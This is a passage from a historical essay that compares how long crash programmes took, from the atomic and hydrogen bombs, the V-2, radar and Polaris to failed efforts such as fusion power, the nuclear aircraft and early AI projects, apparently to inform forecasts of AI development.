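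The evidence does not show how much of the slowdown was due to management, but it suggests that access to knowledge and equipment was not enough. Libya bought everything on offer from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Blanc, 2008), a survey of 52 countries, found very few signs that a state could skip much of the work by acquiring technology from others. Most states that developed a high potential to make nuclear weapons took a decade or two to do so.

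### The Nth Country Experiment

The Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to get the bomb, tested how much of the difficulty lay in designing the weapon. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a credible bomb using only public information. The work ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

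According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the experiment began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified material. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret by looking surprised. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the design took nearly three years and about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, later told the team that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

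The government released the project's report to the Archive in the 1990s, and it drew attention when the Archive publicised it in 2003. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the report as an official study which found that essentially no secrets remained in weapons design. But the experiment covered only a small part of what a country must do, because nobody built the bomb or produced the material for it. The report identified that material as the major expense, and estimated that the plant to make it would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. Design was also a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost.

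The physicists were not typical either. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of research published since the war. Their success shows that a small, able team can repeat a difficult design once others have proved it possible. It is weaker evidence about how fast such a team could design something new.

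### The hydrogen bomb and the gaps between countries

The first five nuclear powers all later built a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses a fission explosion to fuse light atomic nuclei. The dates below come from Ord, and the times from decision to fission bomb come from Hymans.

| Country | First fission bomb | Years from decision | Years after the US | First hydrogen bomb | Years after own fission bomb | Years after the US |
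|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3 | – | 1952 | 7 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 4 or 6 | 1 or 3 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 6 | 7 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 6 | 15 | 1968 | 8 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 9 | 19 | 1967 | 3 | 15 |

The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on the definition. A bomb tested in 1953 used fusion but got most of its power from fission. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955.

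The gap between two countries' first tests is a poor guide to how long the work takes. France tested its first bomb 15 years after the United States but six years after deciding to build one, so most of the gap came before the project began. The Soviet Union, by contrast, already had a small programme during the war and launched its full effort in 1945. By common estimates, its spies saved it one or two years. Britain took twice as long as the United States had, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war.

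The times from fission bomb to hydrogen bomb range from three to eight years. These are upper limits on how long the work itself needed, because they include any period before a government made the hydrogen bomb a priority. China tested its first fission bomb four years after France but had a hydrogen bomb a year before France did.

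## How fast did other weapons and wartime programmes move?

The atomic bomb may be a poor guide to other technologies, because most of its cost went on producing rare materials. Six programmes outside the nuclear field offer a comparison: German chlorine gas in the First World War, the V-2 rocket, British radar, the proximity fuze, the jet engine and the US Navy's Polaris missile. Armed forces eventually used all six. They reached the field between three months and about five years after the major commitment, and between seven months and almost 15 years after the idea.

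Radar has two rows in the table, one for Britain's early-warning network and one for the cavity magnetron, a component that made later radar sets far more powerful. The jet engine has a row for each country. In the last two columns, the first figure is the time to a working device and the second is the time to first use in the field.

| Programme | Idea | Major commitment | First working device | First field use | Years from idea | Years from commitment |
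|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | Sept 1914 | Jan 1915 | Apr 1915 | Apr 1915 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| V-2 rocket | Autumn 1929 | Sept 1939 | Oct 1942 | Sept 1944 | 13.0 / 14.9 | 3.1 / 5.0 |
| Radar network | Feb 1935 | Dec 1935 | June 1935 | Sept 1939 | 0.3 / 4.6 | – / 3.8 |
| Cavity magnetron | Autumn 1939 | Autumn 1939 | Feb 1940 | Spring 1941 | 0.3 / 1.5 | 0.3 / 1.5 |
| Proximity fuze | May 1940 | Aug 1940 | Jan 1942 | Jan 1943 | 1.7 / 2.7 | 1.4 / 2.4 |
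| Jet engine, Britain | Jan 1930 | 1940 | May 1941 | July 1944 | 11.3 / 14.5 | about 1 / about 4 |
| Jet engine, Germany | Autumn 1933 | 1939 | Aug 1939 | July 1944 | 5.9 / 10.8 | – / about 5 |
| Polaris missile | Summer 1956 | Dec 1956 | July 1960 | Nov 1960 | 4.0 / 4.3 | 3.6 / 3.9 |

A dash means a device worked before the government made a major commitment, or without one. For the jet engine, the first working device is the first aircraft to fly on jet power. Several of the dates are judgements, and choosing different events would change some of the durations a great deal.

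### Chlorine gas: from proposal to attack in seven months

Poison gas was an old idea by 1914. The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 had urged nations not to use projectiles that spread it, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* notes. German firms made chlorine in bulk as an industrial chemical. The German army had little reason to try it until the autumn of 1914, when the war in the west settled into trench lines that neither side could break.

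That September an officer in the German supreme command suggested looking into chemical weapons, and the chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers. Its first efforts, shells filled with irritants, had no useful effect on British troops in October or on Russian troops the following January.

By then the chemist Fritz Haber had joined the committee and proposed chlorine. The army trained special troops in January 1915 and began moving them to Ypres, in Belgium, in February. The troops spent much of the next two months preparing their positions and waiting for the wind to blow towards the enemy, and called off seven attempts. They released the gas on 22 April, about three months after their training began.

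The programme was this fast because it needed no discovery, new industry or precise mechanism. The remaining tasks were to persuade reluctant generals, train the troops and wait for the weather. The programme was also small at first. Haber's institute in Berlin became a large weapons laboratory only after the attack, growing to about 1,500 staff by September 1917. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, could not produce a bomb without first building a huge organisation.

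The attack caused panic and opened a gap in the Allied line, but the German high command had doubted the new weapon and had too few reserves ready to exploit its success. British soldiers had basic protection within weeks. The weapon had needed no new discovery, so it was also easy to copy, and Britain made its own chlorine attack in late September, five months after Ypres.

Germany kept introducing new gases, including mustard gas in July 1917, while its enemies improved their masks. 1914-1918-online estimates that gas killed or wounded about 496,000 people from France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the four countries with dependable figures. Gas did not break the deadlock. Some officers who had run the gas war thought it contributed a good deal to the Allied victory, but several later historians have found only local successes.

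The programme looks fast when counted from September 1914. Counting from 1899, when governments had clearly foreseen such weapons, gives almost 16 years. But no army was trying to turn chlorine into a weapon for most of that time, so the longer figure mostly reflects governments' lack of interest in having one.

### The V-2: fifteen years from first interest to first use

German rocketry began as a hobby in the late 1920s, when a craze for spaceflight produced stunts with rocket-powered cars and several small amateur clubs. In the autumn of 1929 the army's ordnance department began to study whether rockets could carry explosives. Walter Dornberger, who headed the programme, wrote in *The German V-2* (1963) that the department found "more fiction than fact". Two years after the study began, one official reported that a liquid-fuel rocket could never leave the ground, because the test apparatus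 weighed 400 pounds and produced 60 pounds of thrust.

In the autumn of 1932 the German army hired Wernher von Braun, an engineering student of about 20, from the leading amateur rocket group. He was one of four people at the centre of the work. Their first attempt to run an engine, that December, destroyed the test stand. By the end of 1934 they had sent a small rocket up about a mile and a half.

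The V-2 itself dates from 1936. That January, Dornberger's superior told him he would get more money only if he could show that his rocket had military value. In March, Dornberger based the requirements on the Paris Gun, which had shelled Paris from about 80 miles away in 1918. The rocket was to fly twice as far as the gun's shells and carry 100 times as much explosive. It needed an engine with about 17 times the thrust of the largest one his team had built, and guidance instruments that nobody on the team yet knew how to make.

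The army opened a research centre for the work at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in May 1937. It began with about 300 people and had almost 17,000 by 1943. Dornberger puts the army's total spending on the site at 300 million marks, excluding mass production.

The major commitment came with the outbreak of war. On 5 September 1939 the army's commander-in-chief ordered the project to go ahead "with all possible means". Dornberger had expected to manage without outside help, but he now gave universities and companies a list of urgent technical problems. The first two launches failed, in June and August 1942. The third rocket flew 190 kilometres on 3 October, three years and one month after the order.

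Those three years are close to the time the Manhattan Project took after its own major commitment, but they followed ten years of army research, including more than two at a purpose-built centre. Counting from the army's 1936 decision to build Peenemünde gives about six and a half years to the first flight and eight and a half to first use.

### Why the rocket took two more years to reach the field

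Almost two years passed between the rocket's first successful flight and the first attacks on Paris and London, in September 1944. The flight had shown that the rocket could work, but the army needed thousands of reliable ones.

Dornberger describes a long run of failures. Four rockets in a row exploded on the launch pad in July 1943. The engineers had no equipment for sending measurements back from a rocket in flight until the end of that year, so they often did not know what had gone wrong. When they began firing over land in Poland, 10 per cent of the rockets fell back on the launch site, 20 per cent exploded on the way up and 40 per cent broke apart just before reaching the target, so fewer than a third arrived intact. The designers made about 60,000 changes after they had supposedly fixed the design for mass production.

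A British raid on Peenemünde in August 1943 killed 735 people but stopped full-time work for only four weeks, by Dornberger's account. The regime then moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, and used concentration camp prisoners as workers. At least 10,000 prisoners died because of the V-2 programme, about twice as many as the rocket killed, according to the National WWII Museum's interview with the historian Michael Neufeld, *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019).

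Dornberger blames the delay mainly on Hitler, who he says dropped the project from the priority list in November 1939, ignored it until July 1943 and so made it at least two years late. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, uses army records to reject this account. In November 1939 Hitler cut the project's steel ration from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month but allowed development to continue. He called the missile revolutionary when he met Dornberger in August 1941, and he approved mass production in late 1942.

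The project's lowest point came in the autumn of 1940, when it fell to third priority for a few weeks, but the head of guidance at Peenemünde reported that his team met nearly all its goals that year. The shortages mostly delayed a factory that the army had begun building before the rocket had flown. Neufeld points out that the factory would have been ready too soon without the delay, since the rocket was not fit for mass production until 1944.

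Neufeld's explanation is more convincing because it relies on documents from the time, whereas Dornberger was defending his own record after the war. Dornberger's list of explosions and design changes also suggests that the main obstacle was technical. More steel in 1940 would not have helped the engineers find out why their rockets were breaking up in 1944.

The army began firing V-2s before it had fixed these faults. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Neufeld (2020) argues in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* that they came too early to be effective, not too late. On that view, ballistic missiles became decisive only when later programmes added nuclear warheads and much better guidance. A technology can therefore be first used years before it makes much difference.

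### Radar and the magnetron

British radar went from proposal to demonstration within weeks. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins, two government radio researchers, proposed detecting aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. Later that month they used an existing BBC transmitter to detect a bomber near Daventry, and by June their own equipment was tracking aircraft. The Treasury did not pay for the first five stations of a coastal network until December. The government made this major commitment because it already had a working device.

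The network was ready for war in September 1939, almost four years after that decision. Most of the work in between was building stations, training operators and finding ways to get their reports to fighter pilots in time. As with the jet engine, there is some doubt about when the idea began, because engineers in several countries had noticed radio reflections from ships and aircraft before Watson-Watt and Wilkins's work in 1935.

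Early radar used long radio waves and needed tall masts. Shorter waves would allow sets small enough for aircraft and escort ships, but no existing valve could produce them with enough power. In 1939 the physicist Mark Oliphant gave this problem to John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham. Their solution, a magnetron, was working by late February 1940. Engineers at the General Electric Company in London redesigned it for industrial production, and the Royal Navy began fitting magnetron radar to ships in the spring of 1941.

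The magnetron is the table's best example of rapid progress by a very small group. Two physicists were able to solve the central problem in a few months because the rest of a radar set already existed and a large organisation was waiting to use the magnetron.

### The proximity fuze

Anti-aircraft shells in 1940 exploded at a time the gunner had set before firing, and they usually missed. A proximity fuze is a tiny radio in a shell's nose that detonates the shell when it passes close to a target. British researchers formally proposed one in May 1940. That August the United States created Section T, a group under the physicist Merle Tuve, to develop such fuzes.

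The principle was simple, but it was hard to make glass radio valves and a battery that could survive being shot from a gun, and then to produce them by the million. In a January 1942 test, about half of a batch of fuzes from a trial production line worked. A year later the cruiser USS Helena shot down a Japanese aircraft with the new shells, less than two and a half years after Tuve's group began.

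American industry eventually made about 22 million of the fuzes for roughly $1 billion, more than half the cost of the atomic bomb. As with the bomb, production took far more effort than the original idea, but with the fuzes the army and navy could use the first good batches while the factories were still expanding.

### The jet engine in two countries

Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry showed little interest, and six years passed before he and some partners founded a company, Power Jets, to build one. In Germany, Hans von Ohain had a similar idea as a student in the autumn of 1933. The aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel paid for his work as a private venture. Both men had engines running in 1937.

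The world's first jet aircraft, an experimental Heinkel, flew on 27 August 1939. Britain's first jet flew about 21 months later, in May 1941. But the two countries' jet fighters entered service at almost the same time. The British Gloster Meteor began operations on 27 July 1944, and Neufeld dates the first deployment of the German Messerschmitt Me 262 to late July as well.

Germany lost its early lead because a short experimental flight required much less than a combat aircraft. Both governments still had to develop powerful engines that could survive repeated use. Germany had not fully done so even in 1944, when the Me 262's engines needed an overhaul every few flying hours. Both countries took about four or five years to get from the government's decision to develop a jet fighter to the fighter's first operations, although Britain had the idea first and Germany was first to fly a jet.

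### Polaris

The US Navy began the Polaris project in December 1956 to launch nuclear missiles from submerged submarines. At a summer study that year, weapons scientists had predicted that warheads would soon be light enough for a small solid-fuel missile. The submarine USS George Washington fired its first Polaris missiles from under water in July 1960 and left on patrol that November, just under four years after the project began.

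Polaris is the only one of the six programmes carried out entirely in peacetime, though its sponsors felt they were racing the Soviet Union. They could draw on a decade of postwar American rocket work, and the Navy already had nuclear-powered submarines. To save time, the shipyard lengthened an attack submarine already under construction and put the missile tubes in the new middle section.

The result again depends on the starting point. During the war, German engineers had considered launching V-2s from containers towed by submarines, so by 1956 the general idea was at least 12 years old, but the specific idea of a small missile with a light warhead was only a few months old.

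### Do the durations cluster?

Measured in years, the time from commitment to field use varies less than the time from idea to field use. The former ranges from 0.3 to 5.0 years, with a median of 3.9, and the latter from 0.6 to 14.9 years, with a median of about 4.5. This is partly because a commitment cannot come before the idea, so the durations from commitment are generally shorter, and shorter durations tend to differ by fewer years.

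Ratios give a fairer comparison. The slowest programme took about 25 times as long as the fastest when measured from the idea and about 20 times as long when measured from commitment, so the times from commitment hardly cluster. Most of that spread comes from chlorine gas. Without it, the ratio is about ten from the idea and a little over three from commitment. The times from commitment therefore do cluster for programmes that had to develop something new, but this pattern rests on seven rows, and one disputed date can weaken it. If the V-2's commitment dates from 1936, the ratio from commitment rises to almost six.

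The length of the Second World War also makes the durations look more regular than they may have been. Five of the eight rows have a commitment in 1939 or 1940. A programme begun then that needed seven years would not have produced a weapon before the war ended in 1945, so it would not appear in a list of weapons used in that war. This limit did not affect the radar network or Polaris, whose commitments came in 1935 and 1956. Both took slightly less than four years, which gives some independent support for a typical figure of around four, though from only two cases.

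The time from commitment to a first working device varied too widely to give a useful typical figure. It was a few months for the magnetron, 1.4 years for the fuze and more than three years for the V-2 and Polaris. British radar and the first German jet worked before the state made a major commitment to them. Governments funded some large programmes to find out whether a device would work, and others because they had already seen it work. Averaging these cases mixes the time needed to solve a scientific problem with the time needed to build factories and train users.

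The delay between a working device and field use varied just as widely. It was zero for chlorine gas, whose first successful test was in battle, four months for Polaris, about a year for the fuze and the magnetron, nearly two years for the V-2, and three to five years for the radar network and the jet fighters. The atomic bomb was near the fast end, since the United States used it three weeks after its first test. The Army could use it in war with only two bombs, so it did not need to produce thousands of reliable copies or fit the weapon into an air force's daily work.

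## Which concentrated efforts failed or took decades?

The radar, V-2 and Polaris programmes all produced technology that armed forces used, so they show how long successful programmes took but not how often such programmes fail. A forecaster who relies on them alone risks survivorship bias, as would one who looked only at the ten nuclear projects that produced a bomb.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten governments each start a crash programme. Five succeed, after 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 years, and the other five never do. A historian who studies only the successes finds a median of five years and, because three of the five had finished by then, gives a new programme a 60 per cent chance of success within five years. When all ten programmes are counted, the chance is 30 per cent within five years and never rises above 50 per cent, however long the sponsor waits.

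The historian may also misjudge why programmes succeed. If all five successful programmes had a forceful director and a large budget, those will seem to explain their success, even if the five failures had them too.

The efforts in the table below missed their goals or have taken far longer than their supporters expected. They help show what goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because they were chosen as well-known disappointments and nobody has a complete list of crash programmes.

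| Effort | Promise | Period | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion | Electricity from fusion | Late 1940s to now | About $5 billion on one US laser by 2012 | No commercial power station |
| US nuclear aircraft | Bombers with enormous range | 1946–61 | $1.04 billion | No aircraft |
| X-ray laser | Destroying missiles in flight | Early 1970s to 1992 | Partly secret | No weapon |
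| Dartmouth summer project | A significant advance towards machine intelligence | 1956 | $7,500 grant | Little joint work |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason and converse | 1982–92 | About $400 million | Working machines with few users |
| Strategic Computing | Intelligent military machines | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Useful components |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Killing on a vast scale | About 1990–95 | Uncertain | Two fatal chemical attacks |

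### Controlled fusion

A fusion power station would have to control the reaction that a hydrogen bomb releases all at once, in fuel far hotter than any solid container could withstand. British scientists began working on controlled fusion in the late 1940s, and in 1957 the Harwell laboratory started up ZETA, a machine that heated hydrogen gas with a powerful electric current.

In January 1958 Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told 400 reporters that ZETA had reached five million degrees and was giving off neutrons, a possible sign of fusion. According to ITER's *Back to the future*, he said under hard questioning that he was 90 per cent sure the neutrons came from fusion. The newspapers were less cautious, and ITER's *Sixty years ago* quotes the Daily Sketch's headline, "A Sun of our own!" Cockcroft predicted that commercial fusion power was about two decades away.

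Some scientists had doubts from the start. TIME's *Toward H-Power* explained that electrical discharges can produce "false neutrons" in other ways, and reported that Peter Thonemann, a Harwell fusion scientist, would not commit himself. Harwell withdrew the claim within months. TIME reported that the neutrons had come from fast atoms hitting slow ones, not from gas that was hot throughout. The foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion research in the UK 1945–1960* attributes the mistake to excitement that overrode judgement.

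Research continued on many fusion designs. Britain's Culham laboratory alone had built more than 30 experiments by 1983, according to UKAEA's *Our history*. In the US, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built the National Ignition Facility, which fires 192 laser beams at a tiny fuel target. Laser Focus World's *Government officials still arguing over National Ignition Facility price tag* reported an expected cost of $3.3 billion and a completion date six years later than planned. The facility then missed a September 2012 deadline for ignition, when fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. By then it had received about $5 billion in federal money, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Livermore cancelled a project to turn the technology into power stations, as Jacobson (2014) reported in *LLNL Terminates 'LIFE' Program to Commercialize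 Laser Fusion Energy*.

The facility reached ignition in December 2022, ten years late. Its lasers still use far more electrical energy than the fusion releases. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) describes using ignition-class shots to test plutonium from nuclear warheads, which is closer to the facility's main purpose than generating electricity. ITER, the international project building a large fusion reactor in France, said in 2024 that it plans to start experiments with the fuel it needs for full power in 2039.

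Fusion power is unfinished after almost 80 years, so its total development time is still unknown. It is also a weak example of a crash programme, because the work has been spread across many countries and designs, without the priority the atomic bomb had. The United States did, by contrast, prioritise fusion weapons, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In May 1946 the US Air Force hired the Fairchild company to study nuclear-powered aircraft, which could stay in the air far longer than aircraft burning ordinary fuel. Scientists who reviewed the idea in 1948 thought it would probably take about 15 years and well over $1 billion. The government cancelled the programme in March 1961, after spending 15 years and $1.04 billion on it. Engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat on the ground but had not built a prototype aircraft.

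The programme worked on two kinds of engine in parallel. General Electric's passed air straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine. Both needed new materials, as well as shielding light enough for an aircraft to carry. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the reactors, later said the work had started at the upper limits of nuclear technology and needed many breakthroughs.

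After the cancellation, GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the goals had kept changing. The programme began as research, became a rush to build a weapon, and returned to research when the Air Force cancelled the bomber in 1956. The Defense Department once took more than two years to make a decision the commission had requested. A disagreement over an indemnity clause delayed one set of reactor experiments by about 18 months. The government spent about $17 million on buildings it used little or not at all.

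GAO concluded that a project this complex could not reach its goal efficiently without more stable objectives. But GAO did not examine whether the changes were justified, and some may have been. Ordinary aircraft were improving quickly, and the Air Force had started its ballistic missile programme in the same year. As missiles improved, the Air Force had less need for a bomber that could fly for days.

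The total cost also makes the programme look more concentrated than it was. The programme spent an average of about $70 million a year, whereas the Manhattan Project spent $111 million in its most expensive month.

### The X-ray laser

The X-ray laser was meant to use a nuclear explosion in space to power beams that would destroy Soviet missiles. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* traces the idea to the early 1970s, when the Livermore physicists George Chapline and Lowell Wood discussed it. Chapline needed several more years to find a workable design. An equipment failure spoiled the first test, in September 1978, but an underground test in November 1980 appeared to show that the laser worked.

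Edward Teller, who had worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, promoted the weapon to the Reagan administration. In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. After another apparently successful test that December, Teller told the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile.

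Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the programme, drafted a reply that called such a weapon "very unlikely", but the laboratory's director preferred that he not send it. However, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) found that Livermore's official reports and briefings, including Woodruff's, contained many statements similar to Teller's. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how accurate Teller's statements were.

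In December 1985 a test showed that the X-ray laser's beam was weaker than the scientists had believed, and attempts to focus it failed. Physicists also found that heat from the bomb could have distorted the earlier measurements. In 1987 an American Physical Society study of beam weapons in general concluded that the technology had to improve by factors of 100 to more than a million, according to The Scientist's *APS*. Underground tests of the laser continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

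Secrecy makes the full cost hard to establish. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) reports that the missile-defence office spent $138 million on nuclear-powered beam weapons, slightly more than it had planned in 1984. That figure excludes the Energy Department's spending. Livermore had also based its timetables on budgets it never received. More money might have produced the disappointing results sooner, but it would not have made the beam brighter in the tests that took place.

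### Dartmouth: a summer on machine intelligence

AI's own concentrated efforts began with a very small one. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for funding for ten people to work together for two months. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

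The Rockefeller Foundation gave the organisers $7,500, a little over half of what they had requested. The participants came to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire at different times in the summer of 1956 and mostly continued with their own research. According to an online history, KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, the only substantial program running there was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had it working before they arrived, so the summer's collaboration did not produce it.

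The meeting was worth its $7,500 because it gave the field its name and brought together several people who went on to lead it. But the proposal's forecast was badly wrong. Machines that can hold a conversation on almost any subject arrived more than 60 years later, and their developers relied on amounts of computing power and digital text that nobody had in 1956.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Governments spent far more on AI in the 1980s, after expert systems had begun to make money. These programs applied rules drawn from human specialists to a narrow task. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) cites an expert system that configured customers' orders for the computer company DEC and saved it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. He finds that the excitement of this period was mostly about such narrow systems, not machines with general human abilities.

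Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The trade ministry opened a central research institute in 1982, staffed largely by engineers on loan from Japanese electronics companies, and spent about $400 million. The planners hoped for computers that could converse in ordinary language, translate documents and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge.

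They chose one main approach, logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. This required many small inferences, so the institute designed special computers with many processors working at once. By 1992 it had several of these machines, some with hundreds of processors, and an operating system and programming language for them.

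This was a real achievement in computer engineering, and the institute met many of its technical targets. But few people used the results, even after the ministry gave the software away. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that the special machines offered little advantage. Faster inference also did not solve the problem of writing down all the everyday knowledge that a conversation requires. So the project finished on schedule without coming close to the intelligent computers that had made it famous.

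### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

The Japanese plan alarmed American officials and helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win support for its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. It began in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised to demonstrate a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

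The plan depended on new chips making faster computers possible, those computers running better software for vision, speech and reasoning, and the three demonstrations using that software. DARPA funded all these stages at once to save time, so the teams building the demonstrations often had to work without the advances they were supposed to use.

By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour in good conditions, but changes in light and shadow disrupted its vision system, and it was far from ready for the Army to use in battle. DARPA ended work on the vehicle soon afterwards. A new manager who doubted the value of expert systems had already cut spending on AI, and the programme moved towards building faster computers.

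The initiative did not deliver the machine intelligence DARPA had promised, and anyone who expected in 1983 that $1 billion would produce it within ten years would have been wrong. It did pay for important work on parallel computers, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, which researchers went on developing for decades. A sponsor who wanted to strengthen the field could reasonably call it a success.

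### Aum Shinrikyo: money and scientists outside a state

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to develop weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming and hoped to cause enough deaths to bring down the state. The group had about 10,000 followers in Japan, assets worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, its own buildings, and several members with advanced scientific training. The police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion, so the group operated for years with little interference.

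Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme began in about 1990 and included several attempted attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone. Its chemical attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Police raided the group's buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, that May.

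Aum had more money than many university departments, but it lacked much of what a state can provide. A small circle around Asahara ran both efforts, loyalty counted for more than competence, and because the work was secret, no outside expert could point out mistakes. Germany's chlorine programme also began with a small group, but it had the support of a large chemical industry and an army.

### What separated these efforts from the successes?

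Successful programmes also faced unsolved technical problems, so such problems alone do not explain failure. Los Alamos still had to solve implosion when the Manhattan Project was near its peak. The size of the gap between existing and required technology may matter more. The V-2 needed an engine about 17 times as powerful as the largest its team had built, while the beam weapons of the 1980s needed improvements of at least 100 times. These figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

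A clear goal helps a research programme but doesn't guarantee success. Everyone at the Trinity test could see whether the bomb had worked, whereas nobody could say exactly what would count as a "significant advance" at Dartmouth. The nuclear aircraft's sponsors changed their minds about what they wanted. The X-ray laser had a fairly definite purpose throughout but still failed.

Loss of interest is the hardest explanation to assess because, as with the abandoned nuclear projects, it may result from failure rather than cause it. The X-ray laser's disappointing test came in 1985, several years before the Soviet collapse reduced the need for a missile defence, which suggests that the technical problems came first. For the nuclear aircraft, technical difficulty and competition from missiles overlapped for years, and it is unclear from the record how much each contributed to the programme's end.

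The best explanation for why the AI efforts fell short is that researchers lacked computing power, data and the ideas needed to use them. McCarthy recognised the need for new ideas in 1977. Asked what human-level AI would take, he answered "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, as quoted by Muehlhauser. He guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. Japan and DARPA began their large programmes about five years later, before anyone had made the breakthroughs he thought had to come first.

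## What makes a concentrated effort fast or slow?

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on nuclear fission during the Second World War, but only the United States had a bomb by the end of it. All five started from the same published discovery, so comparing them is the nearest thing to an experiment on what speeds up or slows down a concentrated effort. The comparison is rough because the countries differed greatly in wealth and in how badly the war damaged them. They also did not work independently, since Britain shared its results with the United States and Soviet spies took results from both.

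### Five programmes, one discovery

The table draws mainly on Ord's comparison.

| Country | Commitment during the war | Main obstacles | Position in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, very large from 1942 | Three years under a weak committee | Two types of bomb |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Error about graphite, no large plants of its own | Partner in the American project |
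| Germany | Moderate from 1939, reduced in 1942 | Unsuitable graphite, little heavy water, poor reactor layouts, divided organisation | Defeated, no working reactor |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut in 1941, moderate from 1943 | German invasion, little uranium, wrong assumption about reactors | No working reactor |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, about 100 researchers | Little uranium | No working reactor |

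The United States was far ahead of every other country in building reactors. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counts about 90 reactors and test assemblies built in six countries by the end of 1946, about 60 of them American and 20 German. The first reactor to work outside the United States started up in Canada in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima.

The United States spent far more than any other country, which may explain its speed, but governments decided how much to commit partly on the basis of what their scientists told them. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, Germany's munitions minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved only some modest building work. That same month, Roosevelt assigned the US Army to build the American plants, although neither country had a working reactor.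 Pessimism in Germany led to a small programme, which had little chance of showing that Germany could build a bomb.

Poor organisation also caused delays, though perhaps shorter ones than the best-known story suggests. Briggs kept the MAUD report, Britain's finding that a bomb was feasible, from the American scientists until Oliphant intervened. Reed points out that an American research office in London also obtained a copy and sent it to Vannevar Bush. Bush described it to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, less than three months after the British committee's chairman approved it. Briggs's neglect therefore probably accounts for months of the about three years of minor commitment.

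Germany's organisation was worse. Heisenberg and the army physicist Kurt Diebner each led a group, and the two groups ran separate reactor experiments until near the end of the war. The army had begun to withdraw from nuclear research in December 1941, when the war in Russia was going badly and the army wanted results soon.

### The German graphite problem

A reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the best graphite he could get and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water, most of which came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. According to Ord, British scientists also wrongly rejected graphite until the Americans corrected them.

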